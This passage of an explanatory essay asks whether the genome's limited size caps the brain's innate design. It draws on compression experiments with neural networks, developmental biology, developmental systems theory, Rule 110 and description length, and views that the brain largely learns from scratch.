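Their experiments use artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. One network, the p-network (for phenotype), performs the task. A much smaller one, the g-network (for genome), contains the wiring rule. Each unit in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, which stands for the tags on a neuron. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of units produces the whole p-network.

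The aim is to find a g-network G that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J = E<sub>0</sub>(G) + λH(G)

E<sub>0</sub>(G) is the error the p-network makes before any training of its own, H(G) is the amount of information in the g-network, and λ sets how much weight H(G) gets relative to the error. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues replaced H(G) with the number of adjustable values (parameters), fixed that number in advance, and then reduced the error.

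In the first experiment, the p-network had to recognize handwritten digits. It had 784 input units, one for each pixel, 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters in all. The researchers gave each unit a ten-digit binary label. For the pixels, the label recorded their position in the image, while the middle units simply had numbers from 1 to 800. Training then went in rounds:

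1. Train the p-network briefly on 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-network to predict the p-network's weights from the labels.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with those the g-network generates, and start again.

After 500 rounds, the researchers generated a p-network and tested it on new images without training it further. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network, generated a p-network that recognized 94% of the digits. Ordinary training from random weights reached about 98%. With a g-network of 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer than the p-network, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing.

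One could suspect that the g-network had only learned which weights are common, and not where they belong. To check, the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections. Accuracy fell to chance, so the placement of the weights was essential. (The shuffled network did learn much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so the mix of values had some use.)

The p-network could do the task "at birth" only because its "genome" already contained information from the training images. In the analogy, natural selection adds such information to an animal's genome over many generations. Zador suggests that one could as well call training artificial networks "supervised evolution", since it covers both what a species acquires over its history and what an animal learns in its lifetime.

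### Does compression help with new tasks?

Zador and his colleagues, like Baum, think that a small genome helps animals cope with new situations. They describe the bottleneck as a regularizer, a constraint that stops a network from fitting the accidents of its training data. Zador notes that genomes can grow much larger than ours, as the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size, and suggests that the limit may therefore be an advantage. This is weak evidence, because a longer genome need not contain more instructions.

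The first test of the claim failed. Shuvaev and colleagues used the g-network trained on digits to set the starting weights of a p-network that had to recognize pictures of clothing in the same format. The p-network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that digits were too simple to make the network learn general features of images.

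They therefore turned to CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, cars and airplanes. The p-network now had nine layers and about 1.4 million parameters. Compression cost more accuracy than it had with digits:

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
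| Handwritten digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

This time the features carried over to a new task, reading house numbers in street photographs. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the training images. Networks that started with either the full weights from CIFAR-10 or the g-network's compressed version, which had 92 times fewer parameters, needed only one. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple features, the network with the compressed version learned faster, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

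Compression seems to preserve general features of images if the original task requires them, but it also seems to pass on specialized features that get in the way. It did not make the networks better at learning the original task. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as the others.

The researchers also tested networks that choose actions. For the video game *BeamRider*, they compressed a network of 3.3 million parameters about 3,500-fold with almost no loss in its initial score, and *Space Invaders* gave similar results. These ratios are the highest in the paper, but less impressive than they look, because full training only doubled the *BeamRider* score.

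In the last task, a simulated cheetah had to run forward as fast as possible. Networks trained in the usual way often found odd solutions, such as tumbling on the head or sliding on the back. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran conventionally from the first attempt, at close to full speed. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both networks did badly at first, but the compressed one adapted within several hundred attempts, much faster than the uncompressed one, which had to unlearn its odd way of moving. This is the clearest case of compression discouraging a solution that works only in one setting, but the compression was also the mildest in the paper, and the network had only 6,092 parameters.

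### Rules for the links between modules

Kurzweil's argument from repeated modules depends on whether a rule can supply the connections between the modules. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested this in an artificial network in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (June 2026).

Their network has to retain recent digits from a stream of ones and zeros. In one task it outputs whether the number of ones among the last n digits is odd, and in the other whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier. The researchers train a single module of 20 to 80 units to handle n = 2, then add an exact copy of it for n = 3, another for n = 4, and so on. The links between modules have to vary from one module to the next, because copying them too had failed in the group's earlier work. The researchers train each link directly or train a small network to generate the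 weights from three numbers, which identify the sending unit, the receiving unit and the module.

With 80 units per module, each link has 6,400 connections, so a network that handles n up to 40 has about 243,000 connections. By the sizes given in the paper, the generator needs roughly 3,000 parameters, and that number hardly grows with more modules. The generated networks solved the same tasks and, with small modules, withstood random disturbances to the links better. However, the disturbances had the same absolute size for both kinds of network, so a difference in typical weight size could explain part of the advantage.

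In the generated networks, the links of different modules closely resembled each other, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90. In the directly trained networks, the links were almost unrelated, with correlations of only 0.05 to 0.14, yet both kinds of network did the same job. A brain whose connections seem to follow no pattern might therefore have a much simpler equivalent, so the complexity of its connectome does not show that its abilities require that much information.

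### From artificial networks to brains

These experiments show that some networks are both useful and easy to compress. Applying this result to human brains requires several more assumptions.

The first concerns scale, because a genome would have to compress an explicit list of the cortex's connections by a factor of more than 100,000, and the best result so far is about 3,500, on a simple game. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further. Removing unimportant connections, a standard technique, would still leave about 260 terabytes to specify for the cortex. With tags, the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because the labels grow at that rate. But this minimum is only the size needed to read the labels. A g-network may need to be larger to produce a working brain, and the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that harder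 tasks require larger g-networks.

The parameter counts also leave out part of the description. The researchers chose the number of layers and the general layout of each p-network, and they used a separate g-network for each layer. They also assigned the labels to the neurons, which a short program can do by counting. Nothing outside an embryo labels its neurons, so its genome must also contain the instructions that put the right tags on the right cells.

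Shuvaev and colleagues, like Hamidi and colleagues, searched by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Evolution has no such calculation and relies on vast numbers of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. In the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, what a p-network learns also changes the g-network of the next generation, as if parents could write their experience into their children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that natural selection can have a similar effect by favouring animals that learn a useful behaviour ever faster, until they barely have to learn it. The search method matters a great deal for whether evolution could have found a compact wiring rule, but not for whether such a rule exists, since a rule found by gradient descent is just as short as one found by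 evolution.

The most important assumption is that real brains are among the compressible networks. Liu, Li and Chen (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits*, using a detailed map of a piece of one mouse's visual cortex. They took 3,285 small columns of 80 to 100 neurons from the map and recorded which neurons in each column connect to which. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and learns to rebuild it from the compressed version. It reduced each column's table of up to 10,000 yes-or-no entries to 32 numbers.

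Given such a set of 32 numbers, the model could generate a new circuit whose statistics, such as the number of connections per neuron and the degree of clustering, were close to those of real columns. In a task that required copying a sequence from memory, networks wired like the generated circuits made errors 51% to 58% smaller, on average, than those of networks with the same number of random connections.

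This shows that cortical wiring has regularities, but not that 32 numbers specify a column. The measures compare overall statistics, which a circuit can match without having the same connections. Turning the 32 numbers back into a circuit also requires the autoencoder's decoder, which contains what the model learned from thousands of other columns. The mouse was 87 days old, so its wiring already reflected experience. Liu and colleagues ignored connection strengths and neuron types, and the study doesn't link the 32 numbers to DNA.

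### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney use the same kind of network, a variational autoencoder, as an analogy for the genome itself. The front half of the network, the encoder, compresses pictures into a narrow middle layer of numbers called latent variables, and the back half, the decoder, turns latent variables into pictures. Because the middle layer is narrow, a network trained on many pictures of horses has to keep what horses have in common, and it can then produce new horses that match none of the originals. Each latent variable usually affects many features, such as the length of a leg, and each feature depends on many variables.

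In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder. Mitchell and Cheney argue that this describes inheritance better than older comparisons. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but the genome has no separate part for each part of the body. A program suggests explicit steps in a fixed order with a fixed outcome. A recipe, the comparison in Mitchell's 2018 book *Innate*, allows for variation between cakes but explains little about the mechanism. They also find it too vague to call the genome one resource among many, as some philosophers of biology do.

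They write that a DNA sequence directly determines how strongly molecules stick to one another. This affects which proteins attach to which stretches of DNA, and so which genes are active in which cells. The genes form a network whose weights evolution has adjusted. The network makes some states of a cell stable and others unstable, like the valleys and ridges of a landscape. A developing cell resembles a ball rolling downhill, an image that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. No single gene makes a valley, because each gene shapes many parts of the landscape and many genes shape each part.

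Mitchell and Cheney say that the model explains and even predicts several facts. If each latent variable has small effects on many features, most traits should depend on thousands of genetic variants, and most variants should affect several traits, which is what geneticists find. Embryos should tolerate many mutations, because the decoder always has to work despite random noise. One genome should be able to produce different bodies in different conditions, as in ants, where the same genome can produce a worker or a queen.

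Breeders regularly change one trait without disturbing the others, which seems hard to explain if every genetic variant affects many traits. In some artificial networks that generate faces, adjusting a particular combination of latent variables changes only a person's age or expression, because the side effects cancel out. Mitchell and Cheney predict that combinations of genetic variants work the same way, especially for traits that the environment has long selected independently.

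Breeders and geneticists already knew most of these facts, so explaining them is a weaker test of the model than predicting a new finding would be. The facts are good evidence against the blueprint but weaker evidence for the comparison with autoencoders, because many of them also follow from any theory in which genes act together in a network. Mitchell and Cheney do not claim that the genome is literally an autoencoder, and they point out differences. A new artificial network learns its compressed code from data, whereas an animal inherits one. An artificial network's decoder is also complete before it produces anything, while an embryo builds its decoder as it grows, with each new type of cell reading the DNA in its own way.

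That last difference matters for the size of the design. The decoder corresponds to the reading machine, and in an artificial network it usually holds far more information than the latent variables. Mitchell and Cheney trace even the proteins in the egg to the mother's DNA, so an embryo's decoder comes largely from the genome. If it instead held far more information than the genome, the genome would be only a small part of what it takes to specify a brain. Mitchell and Cheney accept that one could count the genome and the egg together as the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part, but they do not estimate how much information the egg would add.

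## The view that the genome is one input to a developmental process

Supporters of developmental systems theory, a school of thought in the philosophy of biology, argue that an animal's form arises during development, as genes, cells, tissues and surroundings act on one another. In their view, the genome is one of several inputs to this process. They deny that DNA holds the animal's design in compressed form, a view implied by Mitchell and Cheney's description of the embryo as a decoder.

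One reason for doubting that DNA describes an organism is that the genetic code, the table by which cells translate triplets of DNA bases into amino acids, covers so little. Griffiths (2017), in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution*, writes that the code "runs out of steam" once it has specified the order of amino acids in a protein. It cannot specify a nerve or a type of cell. What happens after the protein is made depends on its shape and on which other molecules it binds to. But the shape largely follows from the sequence, the conditions in the cell and the laws of chemistry. The code's narrow scope therefore does not limit how much of the organism someone could in principle work out from the sequence and those other facts.

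### Developmental systems theory

The dispute is much older than the discovery of DNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* (2022), preformationists believed that an animal's form exists from the start, while supporters of epigenesis believed that it emerges gradually. In 1892 the embryologist Hans Driesch reported that he had shaken sea-urchin embryos at the two-cell stage until the cells separated. He expected each cell to grow into half an animal, but the next morning he found complete swimming embryos of half the usual size. A cell's development must therefore depend partly on which cells are next to it.

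Susan Oyama's 1985 book *The Ontogeny of Information* strongly influenced modern developmental systems theory. In *Varieties of Parity*, Stegmann (2012) describes the theory as a fairly loose set of views and says one of its central ideas is that organisms inherit much more than DNA. In *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, Griffiths and Stotz define development as the reconstruction of a life cycle from resources passed on by earlier life cycles. These resources include genes, chemical marks on DNA, materials in the egg, nests, parental care and habitats.

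Their best example comes from Celia Moore's research on rats. A male pup's sexual development depends partly on how its mother licks its genital area. She treats males and females differently because their urine differs, and the urine differs because the pups have already begun to develop as males or females. One stage of development thus changes the pup's surroundings, which influence the next. A list of the genes and conditions present at conception would not include the licking.

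Oyama concludes from such feedback that development creates the information in an organism, which does not exist at the start. Griffiths and Stotz cite the physiologist Denis Noble for an influential version of a related claim, that biologists should explain the results of development by the whole system rather than by single causes that "encode" them.

Whether Oyama's conclusion undermines the genome's cap on the brain's design depends on what "information" means. Nothing in the starting materials resembles the adult animal, and she is right that nobody could find the adult by inspecting them. But feedback of this kind doesn't lengthen the shortest description of the result, and neither do the interactions inside Myers's embryo. The pup's earlier development produces its urine, and its mother's response is typical of rats, whose brains also grow from rat genomes. The licking can therefore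 be essential and still add few or no bits to a description of a typical male rat.

### From an egg to a working circuit

The pathway from the eye to the midbrain illustrates what DNA contributes at each stage of development. Its fibres form a map by connecting neighbouring points in the eye to neighbouring points in the midbrain. Biologists have studied different parts of the pathway's development in frogs, newts, chicks and mice.

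The embryo first has to start a nervous system in the right place. Hilde Mangold transplanted a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo into an embryo of another species, where it made the host's cells build a second body axis, and a conjoined embryo formed. Biologists call this tissue the organizer. DNA contains the genes for the signals it releases and for the receptors that detect them, but not its location. In frogs, the organizer forms roughly opposite the point where the sperm happened to enter the egg.

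Cells then need to respond to their position. In 1970 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, proposed a simple mechanism for this. A cell at one end of a line keeps a chemical at a constant level C<sub>0</sub>, while a cell at the other end destroys it. Taking the level at the far end as zero, diffusion produces a steady slope:

C(x) = C<sub>0</sub>(1 − x/L)

Here x is the distance from the source and L is the length of the line. Suppose cells switch on one gene where the level is above two-thirds of C<sub>0</sub>, a second where it is between one-third and two-thirds, and a third where it is below one-third. The line then divides into three equal bands, like the French flag the biologist Lewis Wolpert used to illustrate the idea. DNA fixes the two thresholds, because its sequence affects how strongly regulatory proteins attach to it. The tissue's existing layout fixes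 which cells fall into which band. The same two thresholds produce three equal bands in a line of 30 cells or 300, which suggests how a half-sized embryo could have normal proportions.

Cells in the region that will form the eye switch on a gene called *Pax6*, whose protein attaches to DNA and changes the activity of other genes. The same gene, with an identical sequence, also helps form hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. Its effects differ because the cells in each organ already differ in which other proteins they contain and which stretches of DNA their packaging leaves open.

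As the retina grows, dividing cells produce different kinds of neurons in a typical order. Ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, are among the first. They start near the retina's outer surface and move to the inner one. The genome contains the genes for each cell type and for the machinery that moves the cells, while a dividing cell's history affects which type it can produce next.

The fibres must then find their targets. In the 1940s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs, turned their eyes upside down and let the nerves regrow. The frogs struck in the wrong direction when they saw food, and never learned to correct the mistake. The fibres had apparently returned to their old targets, which were wrong for the rotated eyes. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger recalls in a podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, 2022) that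 Sperry argued for molecular interactions when most scientists thought some form of learning wired the brain.

The molecules work much like the tags in Zador's wiring rules. Ganglion cells on the temple side of the eye carry more of a receptor called EphA than those on the nose side. In the midbrain, a signal that repels fibres with this receptor becomes stronger from front to back, so fibres with more receptor stop nearer the front. DNA specifies the receptor and the signal, but a cell's amount of receptor depends on where in the eye it formed. A mouse has about 50,000 ganglion cells in each eye, so specifying a separate target for each would take about 16 bits per cell, or 100 kilobytes in total. By comparison, the gene for a receptor of about 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 coding base pairs, or 750 bytes. The mechanism needs other genes too, but the animal uses many of them elsewhere.

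This first map is rough. A mouse's eyes open about two weeks after birth. Before then, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retina and in effect train its visual system. Neighbouring cells fire together, and connections that are active together grow stronger. The genome specifies the molecules that produce the waves and strengthen the connections, but the layout of the retina determines which cells fire together.

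Many fibres also grow too many branches or reach the wrong place. The animal removes most of the misplaced branches, and many ganglion cells die. The genome supplies the means of removing branches and cells, but which ones survive depends on existing connections and activity. After the eyes open, information from outside the animal also begins to refine the circuit through sight.

### Configuration and program

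Biologists often compare development to running a program. Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint* objects that a program should give the same result every time, while a genome does not. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* adds that the genome's activity changes with conditions inside and outside the cell. Neither objection rules out the comparison, since programs can use random numbers and respond to input.

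A more important difference between a program and a configuration is how much the machine that reads them contributes to the result. A program, in the strict sense, specifies the whole result, even when the machine is simple and general. A configuration selects among the possible outcomes of a process that is already running and that supplies much of the structure. For example, one line in a word processor's settings file can switch every menu to French because the software already contains the French text.

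The genome looks more like a configuration in two ways. First, the effect of a DNA sequence depends on the cell. Quanta Magazine gives the example of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and control gene activity. The same factor can activate genes in one type of cell and suppress them in another, depending on which other factors are present. A cell can also make different proteins from one gene by cutting different pieces out of the gene's RNA copy and joining the rest (splicing).

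Second, a small change can trigger the growth of a large structure without specifying its details. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses cases where the presence of one protein starts the formation of an entire body part. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse version of *Pax6* in parts of developing flies that do not normally form eyes. The eyes that grew there were fly eyes, because the mouse gene had triggered the growth of a structure that the fly's cells could already build.

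Physics can supply much of the structure too. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing described how two chemicals could form a pattern in a uniform tissue:

∂X/∂t = f(X, Y) + D<sub>X</sub>∇²X

∂Y/∂t = g(X, Y) + D<sub>Y</sub>∇²Y

X and Y are the concentrations of the chemicals, f and g describe how they react, and the last term in each equation describes how they spread. X promotes the reaction and Y inhibits it. If Y spreads faster than X, small random differences can grow into regular spots or stripes. A genome could influence the pattern through a few reaction rates and the two rates of spreading, D<sub>X</sub> and D<sub>Y</sub>. Eight such numbers at ten bits each would take 80 bits, however many spots appeared. Biologists have used such equations to model fish markings and the spacing of mouse hair follicles, although it is hard to show that real embryos work this way.

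The genome contains the genes for much of the machinery that reads it, including the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA and the proteins of the ribosome, which makes it unlike a settings file that holds none of the word processor's source code. In Halder's experiment, *Pax6* acted as a setting for the rest of the fly, but most of the instructions for building a fly eye were elsewhere in the fly's own DNA, so the fly's whole genome was much more than a setting for the egg.

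A closer comparison is the source code of a compiler written in the language it compiles. A compiler is software that turns source code into a working program. Its source code describes it fully, or nearly so, but is useless without a working copy of the compiler to process it. Likewise, a genome needs a working cell, even though it encodes most of the cell's proteins.

*Biological information* argues that the coding information in DNA accounts for only a very small part of the organism, because development also requires material, energy and a suitable context. But something can be essential to development and still take little information to specify, as with the nutrients from the womb. Diffusion is largely responsible for Turing's patterns, yet its law fits on one line. At the start of development, the rest of the egg is the main candidate for a large source of information outside the genome.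 Biologists can test this by moving the nucleus of one species into the egg of another.

### Algorithmic growth and Rule 110

Hiesinger accepts that the genome contains what is needed to create a brain, but argues that this is an algorithm that only growth can carry out. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* quotes his description of "algorithmic growth", in which active parts of the genome at each step produce molecules that change which parts become active next. Some steps are possible only at one moment, because they depend on the state the embryo has just reached.

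A cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes according to a fixed rule, shows the idea in miniature. In the automaton called Rule 110, each cell is either 0 or 1. Its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

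The bottom row, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. Eight bits specify it completely. Starting with a single 1, with only 0s on either side, the first seven steps are:

```
start    00000001
step 1   00000011
step 2   00000111
step 3   00001101
step 4   00011111
step 5   00110001
step 6   01110011
step 7   11010111
```

At step 3, for example, the second 1 from the left has a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right. The table gives 1 for 110, so that cell stays 1. The 0 to its right has a 1 on each side, and the table gives 1 for 101, so it becomes 1.

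Over more steps, the pattern develops irregular regions that are hard to predict from the table. TechTalks notes that Rule 110 is capable of universal computation, which means that with a suitable starting row it can imitate any computer program. In general, then, one has to run Rule 110 to find out what it does, because no method can work out, for every starting row, whether a certain pattern will ever appear. Such a method could also tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Turing proved that no method can do that.

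But the result is still short to describe. Counting the starting row, the first 1,000 rows contain 500,500 cells inside the region the pattern can reach. To specify all of them, one needs the eight-bit rule, the single 1 at the start, the number of rows (10 bits) and a short program that applies the rule. In the notation for description length,

K(pattern) ≤ K(rule) + K(starting row) + K(number of steps) + c

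Running the rule for longer adds only the few bits needed to write a larger number of steps. Computing time is a separate quantity, related to what Charles Bennett calls logical depth.

Hiesinger says in TechTalks that one gigabyte of genomic information can produce "much much more information" through growth. That is true of an explicit list of the result, but not of its shortest description. He makes the same distinction in the Brain Inspired interview, where he says that a bit-by-bit description of the end point would be long but a description of what it needs to grow would be very short. So algorithmic growth is consistent with the limit set by the genome's size, and his account explains how a small genome could produce a large innate design.

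It is also a good reply to the AI researchers he criticizes, who argue that a gigabyte is too little to specify a brain, so nearly everything must come from learning. Like Ehrlich, they mistakenly compare the genome with an explicit list of connections.

Hiesinger goes further and argues that nobody can get human intelligence without growing it. Rule 110 does not support that claim, because it shows only that some processes have no general shortcut. It does not show that brain development is one of them, or that no other process could reach an equally capable result. The g-networks of Shuvaev and colleagues produced working artificial networks without any growth, but those networks were far simpler than brains, so they do not refute the claim.

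### Whether genes have a special role

On this view, genes are one input to development among several, yet biologists speak of genetic information but rarely of information in a nest. Griffiths and Stotz credit Oyama with pointing out that biologists apply a double standard, treating a feature as important when a gene has it and ignoring it when something else does. The parity thesis originated in this criticism. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, breaks the thesis into three claims: development has many causes, none of them is sufficient alone, and no fundamental division separates genetic causes from the rest. Almost everyone accepts the first two. The third does not mean that all causes are equally important, and supporters of the thesis have repeatedly rejected that reading.

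The main reply is that causes differ in how finely they control their effects. The philosopher James Woodward compares a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what a listener hears, but only the dial selects among many stations. DNA resembles the dial when a cell makes RNA, because different DNA sequences produce different RNA molecules. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, is more like the switch. The philosopher Kenneth Waters points out that changing the enzyme mostly slows or stops the copying.

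Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a quantity:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect E, in bits, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone sets the cause C. The hat means that the person sets C's value instead of observing it, which separates causes from correlations.

Griffiths describes a toy model in which polymerase is present half the time and N possible DNA sequences are equally likely. The presence of polymerase determines only whether RNA is made, so polymerase has a specificity of 1 bit. The DNA sequence determines which RNA is made, but only in the half of cases where polymerase is present, so the DNA has a specificity of ½ log<sub>2</sub>N bits. This exceeds 1 bit when there are more than four possible sequences. For a stretch of 300 base pairs, N is 4<sup>300</sup>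 and the DNA's specificity is 300 bits.

These numbers depend on which differences we compare. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues point out that specificity is undefined until we assign a probability to each value of the cause. The cells of one body have almost the same DNA, so DNA scores close to zero when we compare a neuron with a liver cell. The differences in their RNA come from proteins, chemical marks and signals from other cells.

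Splicing can also select among many alternatives. By combining different pieces, fly cells can make 38,016 versions of a protein from the gene *Dscam1*, which helps neurons tell their own branches from those of other neurons. Selecting one version can involve as much as 15 bits of information. Ferreira Ruiz reports that Griffiths and colleagues found the specificity of splicing factors comparable to that of DNA, while the philosopher Marcel Weber used the same measure to argue that DNA still scores higher. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017) defends singling out genetic causes against the challenges that Griffiths and colleagues raised. The fly's DNA specifies the pieces that make up all 38,016 versions, so the genome's contribution includes the options from which splicing selects.

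Ferreira Ruiz argues that specificity combines two independent properties: how reliably each value of the cause goes with its own value of the effect, and how many values there are. A light switch is perfectly reliable in this sense, since each position has its own result, but it has only two positions. The distinction helps explain why philosophers disagree about what counts as specific. The number of values matters most for description length, because a cause with two states can supply at most one bit.

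The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith gave a different reason for saying that DNA carries information about the body. He argued that natural selection has shaped DNA sequences for their effects, much as a programmer writes code for what it will do. The weather also affects development, but no such process shaped it to do so. *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* adds that Maynard Smith was mainly trying to explain evolution, and saw DNA as what keeps information constant across generations.

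Natural selection shapes more than DNA, which is a problem for this defence. Male brush turkeys build mounds that incubate their eggs, and selection presumably favoured good mounds. One can answer that the birds' genomes explain their building, but that answer is harder to give in another case that Griffiths and Stotz describe. Young cuckoos can become imprinted on the host species that raises them, and later lay their eggs in that species' nests. Two lineages with the same imprinting mechanism can then differ in their hosts. This difference is passed down without being in the DNA, and it may lead one lineage to outcompete the other.

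So DNA is not the only channel of inheritance, and Maynard Smith's criterion doesn't set it apart completely. But the cuckoo case also shows that another channel may carry very little information, since identifying one host among 100 possible species takes less than seven bits. Developmental systems theory lists many things that animals inherit, but the cap could be seriously wrong only if some of them contain a great deal of information about the brain's innate design.

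For the total, it does not even matter which resource biologists call the source of information. *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* recounts that Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray considered treating one resource as the source and the others as background conditions, and saw no principled reason for choosing one over another. Description length allows the same freedom. The sum of contributions to a mind started with the genome and added the rest of the egg, but one can equally start with the egg and add the rest of the genome:

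K(genome) + K(egg | genome) ≈ K(egg) + K(genome | egg)

The two totals differ only by a comparatively small correction. So even if the parity thesis is right that calling the genome the source of information is partly a choice, that doesn't change how much information it takes to specify the organism.

### Chance in development

Experiments on flies show that chance events in development can affect how neurons connect. Kevin Mitchell tells Pioneer Works about neurons that almost always connect to the same muscles. When he mutated a particular gene, they sometimes connected and sometimes didn't, so the mutation changed the odds without determining the outcome in any one fly. He thinks evolution has made development robust against such noise, and that genetic variation can weaken that protection.

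Chance can also produce lasting differences in behaviour between healthy animals. In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (2020), Gerit Linneweber and colleagues, including Hiesinger, studied a group of neurons in the fly's visual system whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain. The size of this asymmetry varied even among flies with nearly identical genomes, and the differences were not heritable. Flies with greater asymmetry walked more directly towards visible objects.

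The researchers also tested whether the wiring caused the behaviour. When they silenced the neurons, the link between anatomy and behaviour disappeared. Flies also headed for objects more accurately when the researchers made their wiring more asymmetric. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation alone, although they concern one circuit and one kind of behaviour.

In this case the genome sets only a range of likely asymmetries, and chance determines the value in each fly. The experiment also shows that a trait can be innate without being specified by the genome, though people often treat the two as the same. A fly's asymmetry arises as its brain develops and needs no learning, but nobody could predict it from the fly's DNA.

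## The view that the genome builds a learner and experience fills it

Both chance and experience can change a brain in lasting ways that DNA does not specify. Some researchers think that DNA supplies learning rules, a coarse layout for the brain and a set of drives, and that an adult mind gets most of its content by learning from experience. This view is compatible with the limit that the genome's size places on innate design. Its supporters disagree with Zador about how the genome uses its limited space, because they think most of a human brain starts out able to learn but without any skills.

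### From Turing's notebook to the universal learner

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed making a thinking machine by programming it to imitate a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He offered no biological evidence for this.

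In 1973 the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and two colleagues, Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin, suggested how experience could settle the details of the brain's wiring that the genome leaves open. In their account, growing nerve fibres form more synapses than the adult will keep. Each new synapse is unstable, and the activity passing through it determines whether it becomes permanent or disappears. The genome sets the limits of this process, such as which cells can connect and what activity preserves a synapse. In a newborn mammal's muscles, for example, several nerve cells contact each fibre, and all but one soon withdraw.

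Selection of this kind can add a lot of information. If a brain grew 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and kept half, a record of which ones survived could take up to 25 terabytes. How much of that information comes from the outside world depends on what caused the activity.

*Rethinking Innateness* (1996), a book by Jeffrey Elman and five co-authors, distinguishes three ways a genome could shape the brain. The genome could specify knowledge directly, by setting the strengths of individual connections; it could specify an architecture, such as the number of layers in the cortex; or it could control timing, such as when a region matures. The book argues that the genome rarely sets individual connections in the cortex, because there are too many, while architecture and timing take little information to specify.

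Elman's own example of timing was an artificial network that learned to predict the next word in sentences with nested clauses. It failed when it started with all the sentences and a full-sized memory, but succeeded when its memory started short and grew. One innate setting, the timing of memory growth, seemed able to replace innate grammar. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found no advantage in starting small. The example shows how timing could matter, but it is poor evidence that children depend on it.

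In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell went further and proposed that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. On his account, only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. He contrasts this with evolved modularity, the theory of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of specialized programs, each evolved to solve one problem, such as recognizing faces or choosing a mate.

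Cannell argues from the genome's limited space. Much of the genome serves metabolism and other organs, and he thinks most of the brain's share goes into the machinery of neurons and synapses. The rest is too small to list a large brain's connections, so he thinks the genome specifies only how whole modules connect, and simple repeated patterns fill in each module. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons by his count, but he sees no reason to think its initial design is more complex than any other module's.

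Cannell adds that evolution favours short designs, because extra DNA takes energy to copy every time a cell divides and short solutions are easier to find. The energy needed can't be a very severe burden, given how large the lungfish's genome is. The second argument is stronger, because each added bit doubles the number of possible designs. But evolution can add a few bits at a time and keep those that help, so it doesn't have to find a long design all at once. Cannell says that these considerations are hard to quantify.

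He also concedes that the same regions of the cortex do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that this seems to favour evolved modularity. But a cortex that was a general learner would show the same pattern if fibres from the eyes always arrived in one place and fibres from the ears in another. Researchers can test this by sending the fibres somewhere else.

### A learning part and a steering part

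Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the most detailed recent version of the view. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its output at first helps the animal no more often than random output would. A blank flash drive and an artificial neural network with random starting weights both meet this definition.

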